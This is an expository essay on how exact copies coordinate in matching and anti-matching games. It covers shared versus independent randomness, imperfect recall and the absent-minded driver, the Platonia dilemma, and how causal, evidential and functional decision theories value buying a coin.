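Hu and colleagues gave an informal proof that other-play is the best algorithm for two players who train separately and share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof: several plans can tie for the best score and still be incompatible with each other. Suppose two players with two identical levers play twice and match in the first round. They are guaranteed to match again if both pull the same lever as before or if both switch, but they fail if one stays and the other switches. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this kind of problem may explain why other-play programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi scored about 8 points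 less with partners from separate training runs than with their own training partners.

To fix this, they add a shared rule for breaking ties and prove that other-play is then optimal for this problem. But they don't find this satisfying, because the aim was for players to coordinate without arbitrary agreements. They suggest that a better test would let designers agree on general ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds. Exact copies, by contrast, share all of these. They can therefore easily break ties between compatible habits, but sharing everything doesn't determine which copy should show heads.

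Goranko and colleagues reach a similar result by pure reasoning. They study games in which all players win or all lose, and consider what a player can do if it must ignore the names of actions and players. Each player has its own set of actions, so "heads for player 1" and "heads for player 2" are related only through which combinations of actions win. They call two actions structurally equivalent if some renaming that preserves the game turns one into the other. A player who ignores names has no basis for treating equivalent actions differently.

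This gives Goranko and colleagues a rule against what they call bad player symmetries. If player 1 has a reason to choose an action, and player 2 has an equivalent action, then player 2 has the same reason to choose it. If the two actions lose together, player 1 should avoid its own where possible. As they put it, each player wants to play in a way that would coordinate with itself if it had to fill every role.

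The rule can help players win. In one game, player 1 has a tempting action that wins against two of player 2's actions, and player 2 has an equally tempting action that wins against two of player 1's. If both choose their tempting actions, they lose. Each player also has one action that wins only against a single action of the other's, and these two actions form a pair. Once both players see that the tempting actions lose against each other, and that the remaining alternatives also have equivalents they lose against, they can each choose their half of the pair and win.

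The rule doesn't help in the penny games. Without names, all four actions (heads and tails for each player) are equivalent, so each one loses when paired with some equivalent action. Goranko and colleagues describe the unlabelled matching game as the simplest nontrivial example of a game that no principle of this kind can solve. The same is true of the anti-matching game, because the two games are identical without labels.

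They also observe that names would make such problems trivial, since players could agree always to take the alphabetically first winning combination. This shows why exact copies find one penny game so much easier than the other. In the matching game, the first winning combination is heads–heads, and each copy knows that its part is heads. In the anti-matching game, it is heads–tails, and neither copy knows which half is its own. The copies have names for their actions but not for themselves:

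| What the players share | Best chance in the matching game | Best chance in the anti-matching game |
|---|---|---|
| No names | ½ | ½ |
| Names for the actions only | 1 | ½ |
| Names for the actions and the players | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that each player follows the same policy and has an independent coin.

### Is this a problem for superrational theories?

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the penny games to raise a difficulty for theories that account for copies. Superrationality is the idea that players who know they reason identically should expect to make the same choice, and should choose accordingly. Theories that generalize this idea treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places.

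Superrational copies do better in the matching game than in the anti-matching game, although the two differ only in the names of one player's actions. Under standard game theory, such names shouldn't matter, so superrational theories violate one of its conditions of rationality. The post calls this violation "unfixable in principle", because no theory could enable a copy to win the anti-matching game.

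The author thinks the reasoning is right in both games and that our expectations are wrong. Even in symmetrical games, superrationality does not guarantee a unique solution, or an equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. It had inspired hopes that theories of this kind would guarantee such general results for every game.

One commenter replies that the freedom to rename actions was never meant for players who don't know which of two identical people they are. Game theorists can usually ignore that uncertainty, but here we have to be careful what we assume. If the players could see their own numbers, for example, player 1 could choose the first action and player 2 the second. The author answers that the copies are supposed to be the same in every respect, because that guarantees they act alike. If we gave them numbers, we could no longer be sure that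 they would act alike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

The author is right that we can't assume perfect sameness only when it helps the players, but this doesn't answer the commenter's point about renaming. If the players are perfect copies, their pairing is part of the situation, so a renaming that ignores it changes the problem.

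Another commenter makes this point in terms of isomorphism, arguing that two games are equivalent only if the renaming preserves all the relevant structure, which here includes which action each player calls heads. If we keep this information when we rename the actions, the apparent anomaly goes away. The author objects that this explains nothing, since one could defend any strange theory in the same way. Someone who claimed that the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots could say that sunspots are part of the relevant structure.

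That objection fails because there is an independent reason to include the pairing: it determines which outcomes are possible, as the walkers in the corridor show. Sunspots ordinarily have no effect on what either prisoner does or receives, but we would include them too if they controlled the players' choices. Any theory of what copies should do has to take the pairing into account, so including it is not an excuse invented to save superrationality.

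A third commenter, who works on distributed computing (the study of computers that cooperate over a network), argues that the games were never the same problem. In that field, getting machines to agree and getting them to act differently are separate tasks, and whether each is possible depends on the communication and timing available. The author replies that messages are useless between perfect copies, because each copy already knows it will receive the same message it sends. The commenter points out that messages would help if the copies had independent coins, since they could exchange random numbers and use them to choose a leader. The author agrees.

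The distinction supports the view that the two games require different things of copies, but it doesn't fully answer the post. Its author already agrees that copies find one task easier than the other. The question is why a difference in names should make one task harder, and the pairing explains this more directly.

The author also says that classical game theory is neater because changing the labels makes no difference to it. This is true, but a player who follows the equilibrium that respects every symmetry will toss a coin in both games. Against a copy with its own coin, that player wins the matching game only half the time, whereas always showing heads would win every time.

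Another reply is that the outcome "I say heads and my copy says tails" is impossible for superrational players without a source of chance, so the games look equivalent only because we have included outcomes that can't occur. The author responds that the description doesn't require us to treat these outcomes as possible. It needs only statements of the form "if this happens, the payoff is 1", which can be true even if the first part is impossible, just as "if 1 + 1 = 3, the circle can be squared" is true in ordinary logic.

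But in ordinary logic, an impossible condition implies anything. "If I say heads and my copy says tails, we get 1" is true, and so is "if I say heads and my copy says tails, we get 0". Such statements can't establish that the two payoff tables are equivalent, because they would let us fill the impossible cells with any numbers. The table could instead describe how the organiser would pay any two players, including players who are not copies. The cells would then have a definite meaning, but the tables would be equivalent only as rules for players in general. It wouldn't follow that a copy faces equivalent decisions under them.

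The claim that superrational theories must violate a reasonable condition about names therefore fails. They violate it only if we rename one player's actions without also renaming the pairing. The warning about expectations still holds. A player needs more than a payoff table to decide how to act with a copy, and knowing that both players are rational and want the same thing doesn't ensure that they can reach the best outcome in the table.

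## Independent coins and shared coins

Exact copies with no source of randomness always lose the anti-matching game if heads in one room also counts as heads in the other. They can win half the time if each copy has its own coin, but they still always lose if they share one coin.

### A coin for each copy

Suppose each copy tosses a coin, which may be weighted, and shows whichever face lands up. The copies have made the same plan, so both coins land heads with the same probability *p*. But the coins are independent, so neither copy can learn anything about the other's coin from its own. The eastern copy shows heads and the western copy tails with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely. Their chance of winning is therefore

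2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)².

A square is never negative, so the chance can't exceed ½, and it equals ½ only if the coins are fair.

| Probability of heads | Chance of winning the anti-matching game | Chance of winning the matching game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This limit holds only because both coins are weighted the same way. If one always landed heads and the other always landed tails, the copies would win every time, but they have no way to decide who gets which coin.

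Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, found the same limit in machine-learning programs. They used six existing methods to train programs in which both players follow one shared policy. The pair never won when each player took the action the policy made most probable, and won half the time when each drew its action at random using the policy's probabilities. The abstract calls these programs deterministic and puts their success rate near 0.5, but the detailed results show they reached 0.5 only with random draws. Two other methods won every time, one by having the players act in a fixed order and the other by letting them see each other's random numbers.

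### When two coins are really one

Now suppose both copies see the result of a single coin toss. They can show the face that landed up or the opposite face, but they will make the same choice, so their pennies match. Weighting the coin changes how often they match on heads or on tails, but they lose either way, so their chance of winning is 0 for every weighting.

We can cover both kinds of coin with one formula. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two copies' coins, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. If each lands heads with probability *p*, they differ with probability

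2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*).

Fair coins with a correlation of −1 would always differ, so the copies would always win. But the copies can't produce a negative correlation by combining shared and independent coins. Suppose they use a shared coin to choose a weighting, and then each tosses a separate coin with that weighting. They win at most half the time with any weighting, so they also win at most half the time on average. To do better, they would need an outside source that could send them different signals.

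Whether a coin is shared can depend on when someone tosses it. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin, writes "heads" in a notebook, and then steps into a machine that copies both person and notebook. Neither copy could have predicted the toss, but both now have the same result, so it can't help them act differently. A printed table of random digits or the thousandth digit of pi doesn't help either, because both copies would get the same digits from it. If each copy tosses a coin after the copying, the results can differ.

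Computers often have this problem because many of their random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A simple generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If 8 or more counts as heads, the tosses are tails, tails, heads, heads. An exact copy of the computer has the same generator and the same seed, so it gets the same tosses. Taking a new seed from the clock doesn't help if both clocks show the same time. The copies need a separate source of randomness in each room, such as electrical noise in a circuit.

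*The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) deals with this problem in networks of identical machines. In its model, each machine gets its random bits from one source, which other machines may share. The machines communicate through a blackboard that all of them can read. If they all share one source, they can't choose a leader, however long they exchange messages.

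Patil and colleagues define identical, or "homogeneous", players as those that produce the same output whenever they receive the same input and the same string of random bits. Given the same input, such players can act differently only if their random bits differ.

A copy may not know whether its generator is shared. If it assigns probability *c* to both copies having the same seed, and assumes their numbers are otherwise independent, its chance of winning with a fair toss is (1 − *c*)/2. Using the generator can't hurt in the anti-matching game, because the copies are sure to lose without it. Whether a player should pay for a better coin depends on how it reasons about its copy's choice.

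### One player who is asked twice

A person who plays the anti-matching game alone, answering on Monday and again on Tuesday without knowing which day it is, can also use a coin.

Game theorists call this kind of forgetfulness imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein define it using information sets in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). An information set is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart, and a strategy must give the same instruction in all of them. A player has perfect recall if any two situations in the same information set follow the same sequence of the player's earlier information sets and actions.

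The person in our example has an extreme kind of imperfect recall that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness, in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. A person who forgot Monday's answer but always knew what day it was could still win by planning to say "heads" on Monday and "tails" on Tuesday. Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that the player can't use outside aids to keep track of lost information, so our player can't leave a note on Monday saying that the first answer was given.

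This player can use chance in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws a complete plan once, before Monday, and follows it on both days. With a behavioural strategy, the player makes a new draw each time they have to answer. The distinction matters here because one player acts twice, unlike in the earlier case of two separate players who each act once.

Both days are in one information set, so the only complete plans are to always say "heads" or to always say "tails". Both lose, so every mixed strategy is worth 0. A behavioural strategy that says "heads" with probability *p* each time wins with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a fair coin is worth ½. The mixed strategy is a single coin toss shared by the Monday and Tuesday selves, while the behavioural strategy gives each an independent toss.

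Conversely, we can treat many players as one. Piccione and Rubinstein describe Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation. Its agents have the same interests and act at different times, but the organisation may have to give them all the same simple instructions, or they may be unable to communicate. The anti-matching copies are an organisation with two agents who receive the same instruction. They lose if the instruction is "heads" or "tails", but they can win if it is "toss a coin".

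### Why Kuhn's theorem needs perfect recall

Game theorists can usually ignore the difference between these two kinds of strategy because of Harold Kuhn's 1953 equivalence theorem. As *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that gives the same probability of reaching each point in the game.

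The Monday–Tuesday game shows what can go wrong without perfect recall. These are the chances of each pair of answers if the player uses a fair coin:

| Strategy | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: toss once for both days | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Behavioural: toss again each day | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

As Kuhn's theorem predicts, no behavioural strategy can reproduce the first row. It would have to make heads–tails impossible, so *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0. But then *p* would be 0 or 1, and the player would give the same answer on every run of the game.

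No mixed strategy can reproduce the second row either, because a mixed strategy never produces heads–tails. This second failure is why a player using a mixed strategy loses the anti-matching game, and it requires absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that without absentmindedness, some definite plan does at least as well as any given behavioural strategy. They consider one information set at a time. If the player can pass through it only once, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the available actions, so always taking the best action can't lower it. If the player can pass through it twice, the expected payoff can include a product such as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

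They also prove that, in any decision problem with absentmindedness, we can choose the payoffs so that a behavioural strategy beats every definite plan. They give a payoff of 1 to a single course of events in which the player acts differently at two points it can't tell apart, and 0 to all others. This is like the anti-matching game if heads–tails won but tails–heads didn't, in which case the player's best chance of winning would be ¼.

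In other games with imperfect recall, the mixed strategy does better. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that behavioural strategies are as powerful as mixed ones only if the player has perfect recall. For example, suppose a player always knows what day it is but has forgotten Monday's answer by Tuesday. The player wants the two answers to differ and a rival to be unable to predict them. One coin toss on Sunday could decide which of two envelopes, labelled "Monday" and "Tuesday", contains "heads" and which contains "tails". The answers would always differ, and the rival could do no better than guess. With a separate toss each day, the player can guarantee different answers only by fixing both in advance, which makes them predictable. So a shared toss can help players who know which part of the plan is theirs.

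### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example of absentmindedness is also from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver is planning a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who misses both spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and on reaching one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

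To get home, the driver has to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. That means acting differently in two situations the driver can't distinguish, so no definite plan can do it. "Always exit" is worth 0 and "always continue" is worth 1. If the driver instead exits with probability *x* each time, the expected payoff is

4*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² = 1 + 2*x* − 3*x*².

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25, while the best choice, *x* = ⅓, gives 4/3. The driver should continue more often than exit because only one order leads home and continuing both times still leads to the motel. In the anti-matching game, either order wins and repeating either action loses, so a fair coin is best.

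The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan once on the road. Suppose the driver can't use chance and has planned to continue at every exit. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the payoff of 1 from continuing. But the driver has learned nothing new, since they knew from the start that they would reach an exit.

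Allowing the driver to randomize doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so Piccione and Rubinstein assign a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit. A driver who could then choose a new probability to use from then on would do best to exit with probability ⅔, twice the planned amount. The only plan the driver would not want to change at an exit is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19.

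The conflict disappears if the driver treats the action at the other exit as fixed. If the probability of exiting there is ⅓, then exiting and continuing now are both worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing and don't commit to either. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency when the problem is analysed carefully.

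The Monday–Tuesday player doesn't have this problem. Suppose the plan was to toss a fair coin, and the player now considers switching to a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. If today is Monday, the new coin will decide both answers, and the chance of winning is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If today is Tuesday, a fair toss has already decided the first answer, and the chance is ½ for any *p*. The two days are equally likely, so the average is *p*(1 − *p*) + ¼, which is highest at *p* = ½, so the original plan is still the best one.

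### More copies and more actions

With more than two copies, the natural extension of the anti-matching game has *n* players and *n* actions, and everyone wins only if all the actions are different. Suppose each copy chooses evenly at random. The first can take any action, the second must avoid one, the third must avoid two, and so on. The chance that nobody collides is

(*n*/*n*) × ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × … × (1/*n*) = *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

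Choosing some actions with higher probability than others would make success less likely. If every copy takes action 1 with probability *p*₁, action 2 with probability *p*₂, and so on, the copies succeed with probability *n*! × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. The probabilities must add up to 1, so their product is largest when they are equal.

| Copies and actions | Best chance that all the actions differ |
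|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.0004 |

For large *n*, each additional copy divides the chance of success by about 2.7. Patil and colleagues report success rates of 0.22 for three players who draw from one shared policy. (They print the expected value as 2!/3², which happens to equal the correct expression, 3!/3³.) They note that such low odds make it hard for a program to discover a solution by trial and error. Even their method, which lets players see each other's random numbers, failed to learn the game with five players.

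Extra actions make the problem easier. If the two robots looking for charging bays each chose independently and with equal probability among *k* identical bays, they would pick different bays with probability 1 − 1/*k*. That is ½ for two bays, ⅔ for three and 9/10 for ten.

### When exactly one of twenty must act

Copies do much better if only one of them has to act differently from the rest. Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the term superrationality, invented a game of this kind called the Platonia dilemma. In the version in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram, and if exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players may not contact each other or agree to share the prize.

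If all twenty reason alike and follow a definite rule, either no telegrams arrive or twenty do. Hofstadter suggests that each player should roll a die and send a telegram only if it comes up "good". With *N* players who each send with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one telegram is

*Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹.

Raising *p* makes it more likely that somebody sends a telegram but also that several people do. The two effects balance at *p* = 1/*N*. For two players that is a fair coin and a chance of ½, the same as in the anti-matching game. For twenty players it is 1/20, with these results:

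| Telegrams | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Exactly one | 37.7% |
| Two or more | 26.4% |

The chance of success hardly falls as the group grows, approaching 1/*e*, or about 36.8%, where *e* is the constant 2.718…. By comparison, twenty copies who all had to choose different actions would succeed about twice in a hundred million attempts.

Each player's own chance of the prize is 1.9%. Hofstadter considers the objection that a player whose die comes up "bad" can't win without sending a telegram, so might as well send one anyway. He answers that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. For those who doubt their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result.

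Players are tempted to break the plan because only the sender gets the money, so their interests conflict. If the other nineteen follow the plan, a player who sends a telegram regardless of the die wins 37.7% of the time, twenty times as often as by following the plan. Hofstadter's reason for not doing this is that the others would reason the same way, and all twenty telegrams would arrive.

Suppose instead that everyone gets the same reward if exactly one telegram arrives. After a bad roll, a player who sends anyway succeeds if none of the other nineteen send, which has probability (19/20)¹⁹. A player who holds back succeeds if exactly one of the others sends, which has probability 19 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁸. These probabilities are equal, at about 37.7%, so the player gains nothing by ignoring the die.

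### Why one copy cannot improve on the best shared plan

This is an instance of a general theorem about common-payoff games, proved by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. Suppose interchangeable players all use the same strategy, and they cannot raise their payoff by all making the same small change to it. Then no player can raise the payoff by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

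One example has two self-driving taxis choosing between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one, which is the anti-matching game with 1 added to every payoff. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss its own fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. If one taxi does this, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does.

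The proof assumes that one player could gain by switching alone and derives a contradiction. Suppose every interchangeable player makes that switch with a small probability *ε*. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to *ε*, and the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to *ε*². If *ε* is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple ones. This small shared change therefore improves the players' payoff, so their original strategy wasn't the best of its kind.

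We can check this with pennies. Say that both copies show heads with probability 0.6, so they win with probability 0.48. A player who switched alone to always showing tails would raise this to 0.6. If both switched for certain, they would always match and lose. But suppose each switches with probability 0.1, independently:

- Neither switches with probability 0.81, and they then win with probability 0.48.
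- Exactly one switches with probability 0.18, and they then win with probability 0.6.
- Both switch with probability 0.01, and they then always lose.

Their overall chance is 0.4968, which is better than 0.48. They can keep making improvements like this until each is tossing a fair coin.

The converse of the theorem is false. In the matching game, tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, but it is the worst shared strategy. Both copies would gain if they both made heads more likely.

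Sometimes the best shared strategy involves no chance. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and 0 otherwise. If they try for the larger reward with independent coins, their chance of success is at most 38.7% by the Platonia formula, so they should all choose *a*.

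The theorem also covers players who are only partly interchangeable. Emmons and colleagues place four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach the robot there and the two next to it. A corner scores 2 points if its guests can get both food and drink, 1 if they can get only drink, and 0 if they can't get drink. If all four robots must use the same strategy, each should hold food with probability 0.41, for an average of about 1.66 points per corner. If only opposite robots must use the same strategy, one opposite pair can hold food and the other drink, and every corner scores 2.

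A fair coin is the best that interchangeable players can do in the anti-matching game, but the theorem doesn't rule out a better result if two players change their probabilities in different ways. Suppose one raises its probability of heads from ½ to ½ + *d* and the other lowers its probability to ½ − *d*. Their chance of winning rises to ½ + 2*d*². If both had raised their probabilities by *d*, the chance would be ½ − 2*d*², and if only one had changed, it would still be ½.

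Emmons and colleagues show that this kind of instability is typical. Except in certain special games where several players have ties between their actions or mixing makes no difference, a best shared strategy can withstand every small change, including different changes by different players, only if it involves no chance. They also generated random symmetric common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared strategy they found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on the game's size.

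Exact copies can't plan to change in different ways, though players who are merely similar might do so by accident. If one player's coin became slightly weighted towards heads, the players' joint chance of winning would stay at ½ as long as the other kept tossing a fair coin. But if the other player noticed the weighting, it could always show tails, and the two would win more than half the time.

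## What decision theories advise against a copy

Suppose each room's fair coin, which has been free so far, now has a price *c* between 0 and ½, and the copies have no other source of randomness. In the anti-matching game, each player can show heads, show tails, or buy the coin and show the side it lands on. The two coins are independent, and each player wants to maximize its own payoff, minus the price if it buys. Whether it should buy depends on what it may infer from its copy reasoning the same way, and decision theorists disagree about that.

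### Four ways to value a coin

The main decision theories all tell a player to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe this as a difference in hypotheticals, or how a player imagines the world would look if the player took each option.

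Evidential decision theory recommends the option that the player would be happiest to learn it had taken. Di Lavore and Román (2023) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* that the option doesn't have to cause the good result, only to be evidence for it. A player who learned that it had shown heads could conclude that its copy had too, so heads is worth 0, and so is tails. A player who learned that it had bought the coin could conclude that its copy had bought one too. Two independent fair coins differ half the time, so the coin is worth ½ − *c*, and the player buys it.

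Causal decision theory recommends the option that would bring about the best result. The player holds fixed everything its action can't affect, including what happens in the other room. Let *q* be its credence, or degree of belief, that the copy's penny will show heads. Heads is then worth 1 − *q*, tails is worth *q*, and the coin is worth ½ − *c* whatever *q* is. Since 1 − *q* and *q* add up to 1, at least one of them is ½ or more, so a causal player always prefers heads or tails to paying for the coin, however cheap the coin is.

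Suppose using the coin takes 0.1 off a player's score and *q* is 0.3. The causal player values heads at 0.7, tails at 0.3 and the coin at 0.4, so it shows heads. Its copy has the same credence and makes the same calculation, so it also shows heads and both score 0. Two evidential players would both use the coin and average 0.4 each.

The causal player has a reason for refusing to buy a coin. If its copy tosses a fair coin, the pennies differ half the time whatever the player shows, so one coin is enough for both players. A player who expects its copy to buy a coin therefore doesn't need one, and a player who expects its copy to show a particular face can show the other. But exact copies can't arrange for only one of them to buy a coin.

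Superrational players do buy the coin. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld explains that the "super" in Hofstadter's term refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", not extraordinary intelligence. He says a player can reason either that its own choice makes the others more likely to choose the same, or that it is settling what the rational choice is for everyone. Either way, the copies have a chance of winning only if they buy the coin.

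Yudkowsky and Soares generalize the second version into functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in several places. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, when a player who follows this theory imagines its decision procedure producing "heads", it imagines the copy's penny showing heads as well.

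If *V* is the payoff and *a* is an option, a player with no special observations maximises one of these quantities:

- **Evidential:** E(*V* | ACT = *a*), the expected payoff given that the player takes the option.
- **Causal:** E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*)). The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the player's action and updates only what that action causes.
- **Functional:** E(*V* | do(FDT = *a*)), which sets the output of the decision procedure and updates everything that depends on it, including the copy's action.

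Evidential and functional players disagree in other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion in an artery makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of the theory, an evidential player avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional player smokes, because the lesion doesn't run its decision procedure. The two theories agree about the pennies because a copy does run that procedure. Updateless decision theory, a related theory that evaluates whole policies, gives the same advice about the pennies, since both copies observe the same things.

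| Theory | Heads | Tails | Coin | Advice if 0 < *c* < ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 − *q* | *q* | ½ − *c* | Don't buy |
| Evidential | 0 | 0 | ½ − *c* | Buy |
| Superrational | 0 | 0 | ½ − *c* | Buy |
| Functional | 0 | 0 | ½ − *c* | Buy |

### Death in Damascus and the merchant's coin

Philosophers know this problem from a story that Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells the man he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

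Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. He wants to be in a different city from Death, just as a player in the anti-matching game wants to show a different face from its copy.

Death, unlike the copy, wants to match, but this makes no difference to the man's decision because the appointment is already in the book. In both cases, the other's choice tends to match the player's, even though the player can't influence it.

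In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who sells coin tosses for a small fee. Death can predict whether the man will buy a toss, but not how the coin will land. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's calculation, in which survival is worth 10 and the fee is Δ. If *q* is the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo, then going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − *q*), staying in Damascus is worth 10*q*, and buying a toss is worth 5 − Δ. Dividing by 10 gives the values for the penny game, with *c* = Δ/10.

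Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is wrong because it never recommends buying the toss, which seems clearly rational since it cuts the risk of death from near certainty to one half. Lu accepts the calculation but disputes that buying the toss is the only rational choice, partly because Death's powers are so mysterious. It is hard to see how anyone could predict every detail of the man's thinking but not a coin toss.

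An exact copy agrees with the player because it goes through the same process, so it doesn't have to predict anything. This makes their agreement somewhat less mysterious. The coins they buy can land differently because nothing in that process determines how they land.

### Why no option stays best

A causal player that has settled on heads can be certain that its copy has too, so *q* is 1, heads is worth 0 and tails is worth 1. If it switches to tails, *q* falls to 0 and heads looks better again. Philosophers call an option *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the assumption that the player has chosen it. Neither heads nor tails is ratifiable here.

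A player that is sure it will buy a coin also has a better option. It is sure that its copy will buy one too, so the copy's penny is equally likely to show either face and *q* is ½. Showing heads without buying a coin is then worth ½, while buying one is worth ½ − *c*.

In *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz examines the source of this instability. His players are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe, and they know it. Suppose both choose option 2. On a common view, we work out what would have happened if one of them had chosen option 1 by imagining the smallest departure from what actually happened. A tiny miracle in that player's brain changes its choice, but there is no reason to add a second miracle in the other brain. So the player would have differed from its duplicate. Yet if a player actually chooses option 1, no miracle occurs, and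 the duplicate chooses option 1 too.

Schwarz asks whether a player can legitimately justify a move by saying that it has a good chance of leading to a particular result when the player is certain that this result will never occur. The question is central for copies because the causal player's value of 0.7 for heads is an average over what the copy might be doing, including showing tails while the player shows heads, which the player knows will never happen.

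*Dutch-Booking CDT* shows how to take money from a causal player by exploiting the gap between what it counts on and what it should expect. In Death in Damascus, a causal player that thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city gives itself a one-half chance of escape. Someone can offer it a side bet as part of the same choice, while it still uses that figure, and a second bet right after it chooses, when it uses its new beliefs about where Death is.

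A single bet can make a causal player lose money against an exact copy. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the pennies differ, and the player chooses heads or tails as part of the purchase. A causal player who thinks the copy is equally likely to choose heads or tails values the ticket at ½, so it buys. The pennies match, and it loses 0.4. An evidential player wouldn't pay anything for the ticket with either choice.

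### Does deliberation rescue the causal player?

Causal theorists reply that, before acting, a player should keep recalculating until its beliefs about its own choice stop changing. Brian Skyrms developed models of this process, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later used similar ones to deal with unstable decisions.

The player starts with a tentative probability *p* of showing heads and expects its copy to be in the same state, so *q* = *p*. It then slightly raises the probability of whichever option currently looks better and recalculates. Suppose each step shifts *p* by a tenth of the difference in value between heads and tails. At *p* = 0.7, heads is worth 0.3 and tails 0.7, so *p* falls to 0.66, then to 0.628, and keeps approaching ½. In the matching game, the same rule moves *p* away from ½, from 0.7 to 0.74 and then 0.788, until the player is certain to show heads.

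Offering a coin for sale doesn't change where the process ends in the anti-matching game. Lu notes that options with a positive probability at the end must be equally good, or the player would keep revising. The coin is always worse than heads or tails, so its probability falls to 0. The player ends up exactly undecided between heads and tails and certain not to buy.

The player must still show either heads or tails. Lu quotes William Harper's view that the player "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", one that shows heads half the time. Lu thinks this would settle the matter, since nobody should pay for randomness they can have for free. Arntzenius likewise thinks that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that this proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities in many of the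 cases it is meant to solve, and tentatively defends an alternative of Joyce's. On Joyce's view, as Lu describes it, an undecided player may pick heads or tails using any arbitrary tie-breaker.

Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post on Ahmed's paper, also called *Dicing with death*, shows how much depends on the tie-breaker. It considers whether Death can predict the result of the man's indecision, the result of the coin, both, or neither. For copies, the equivalent of a successful prediction is that the same thing happens in both rooms:

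| When both copies are undecided | When both copies buy a coin | Two causal players who stay undecided and then pick | Two evidential players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their picks are independent | The coins are independent | ½ | ½ − *c* |
| Their picks are independent | The coins always match | ½ | 0 |
| Their picks always match | The coins are independent | 0 | ½ − *c* |
| Their picks always match | The coins always match | 0 | 0 |

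If the picks are independent, causal players do better than evidential ones because they don't pay for randomness. The coins could always match, for example if a merchant sold both copies the same recorded toss.

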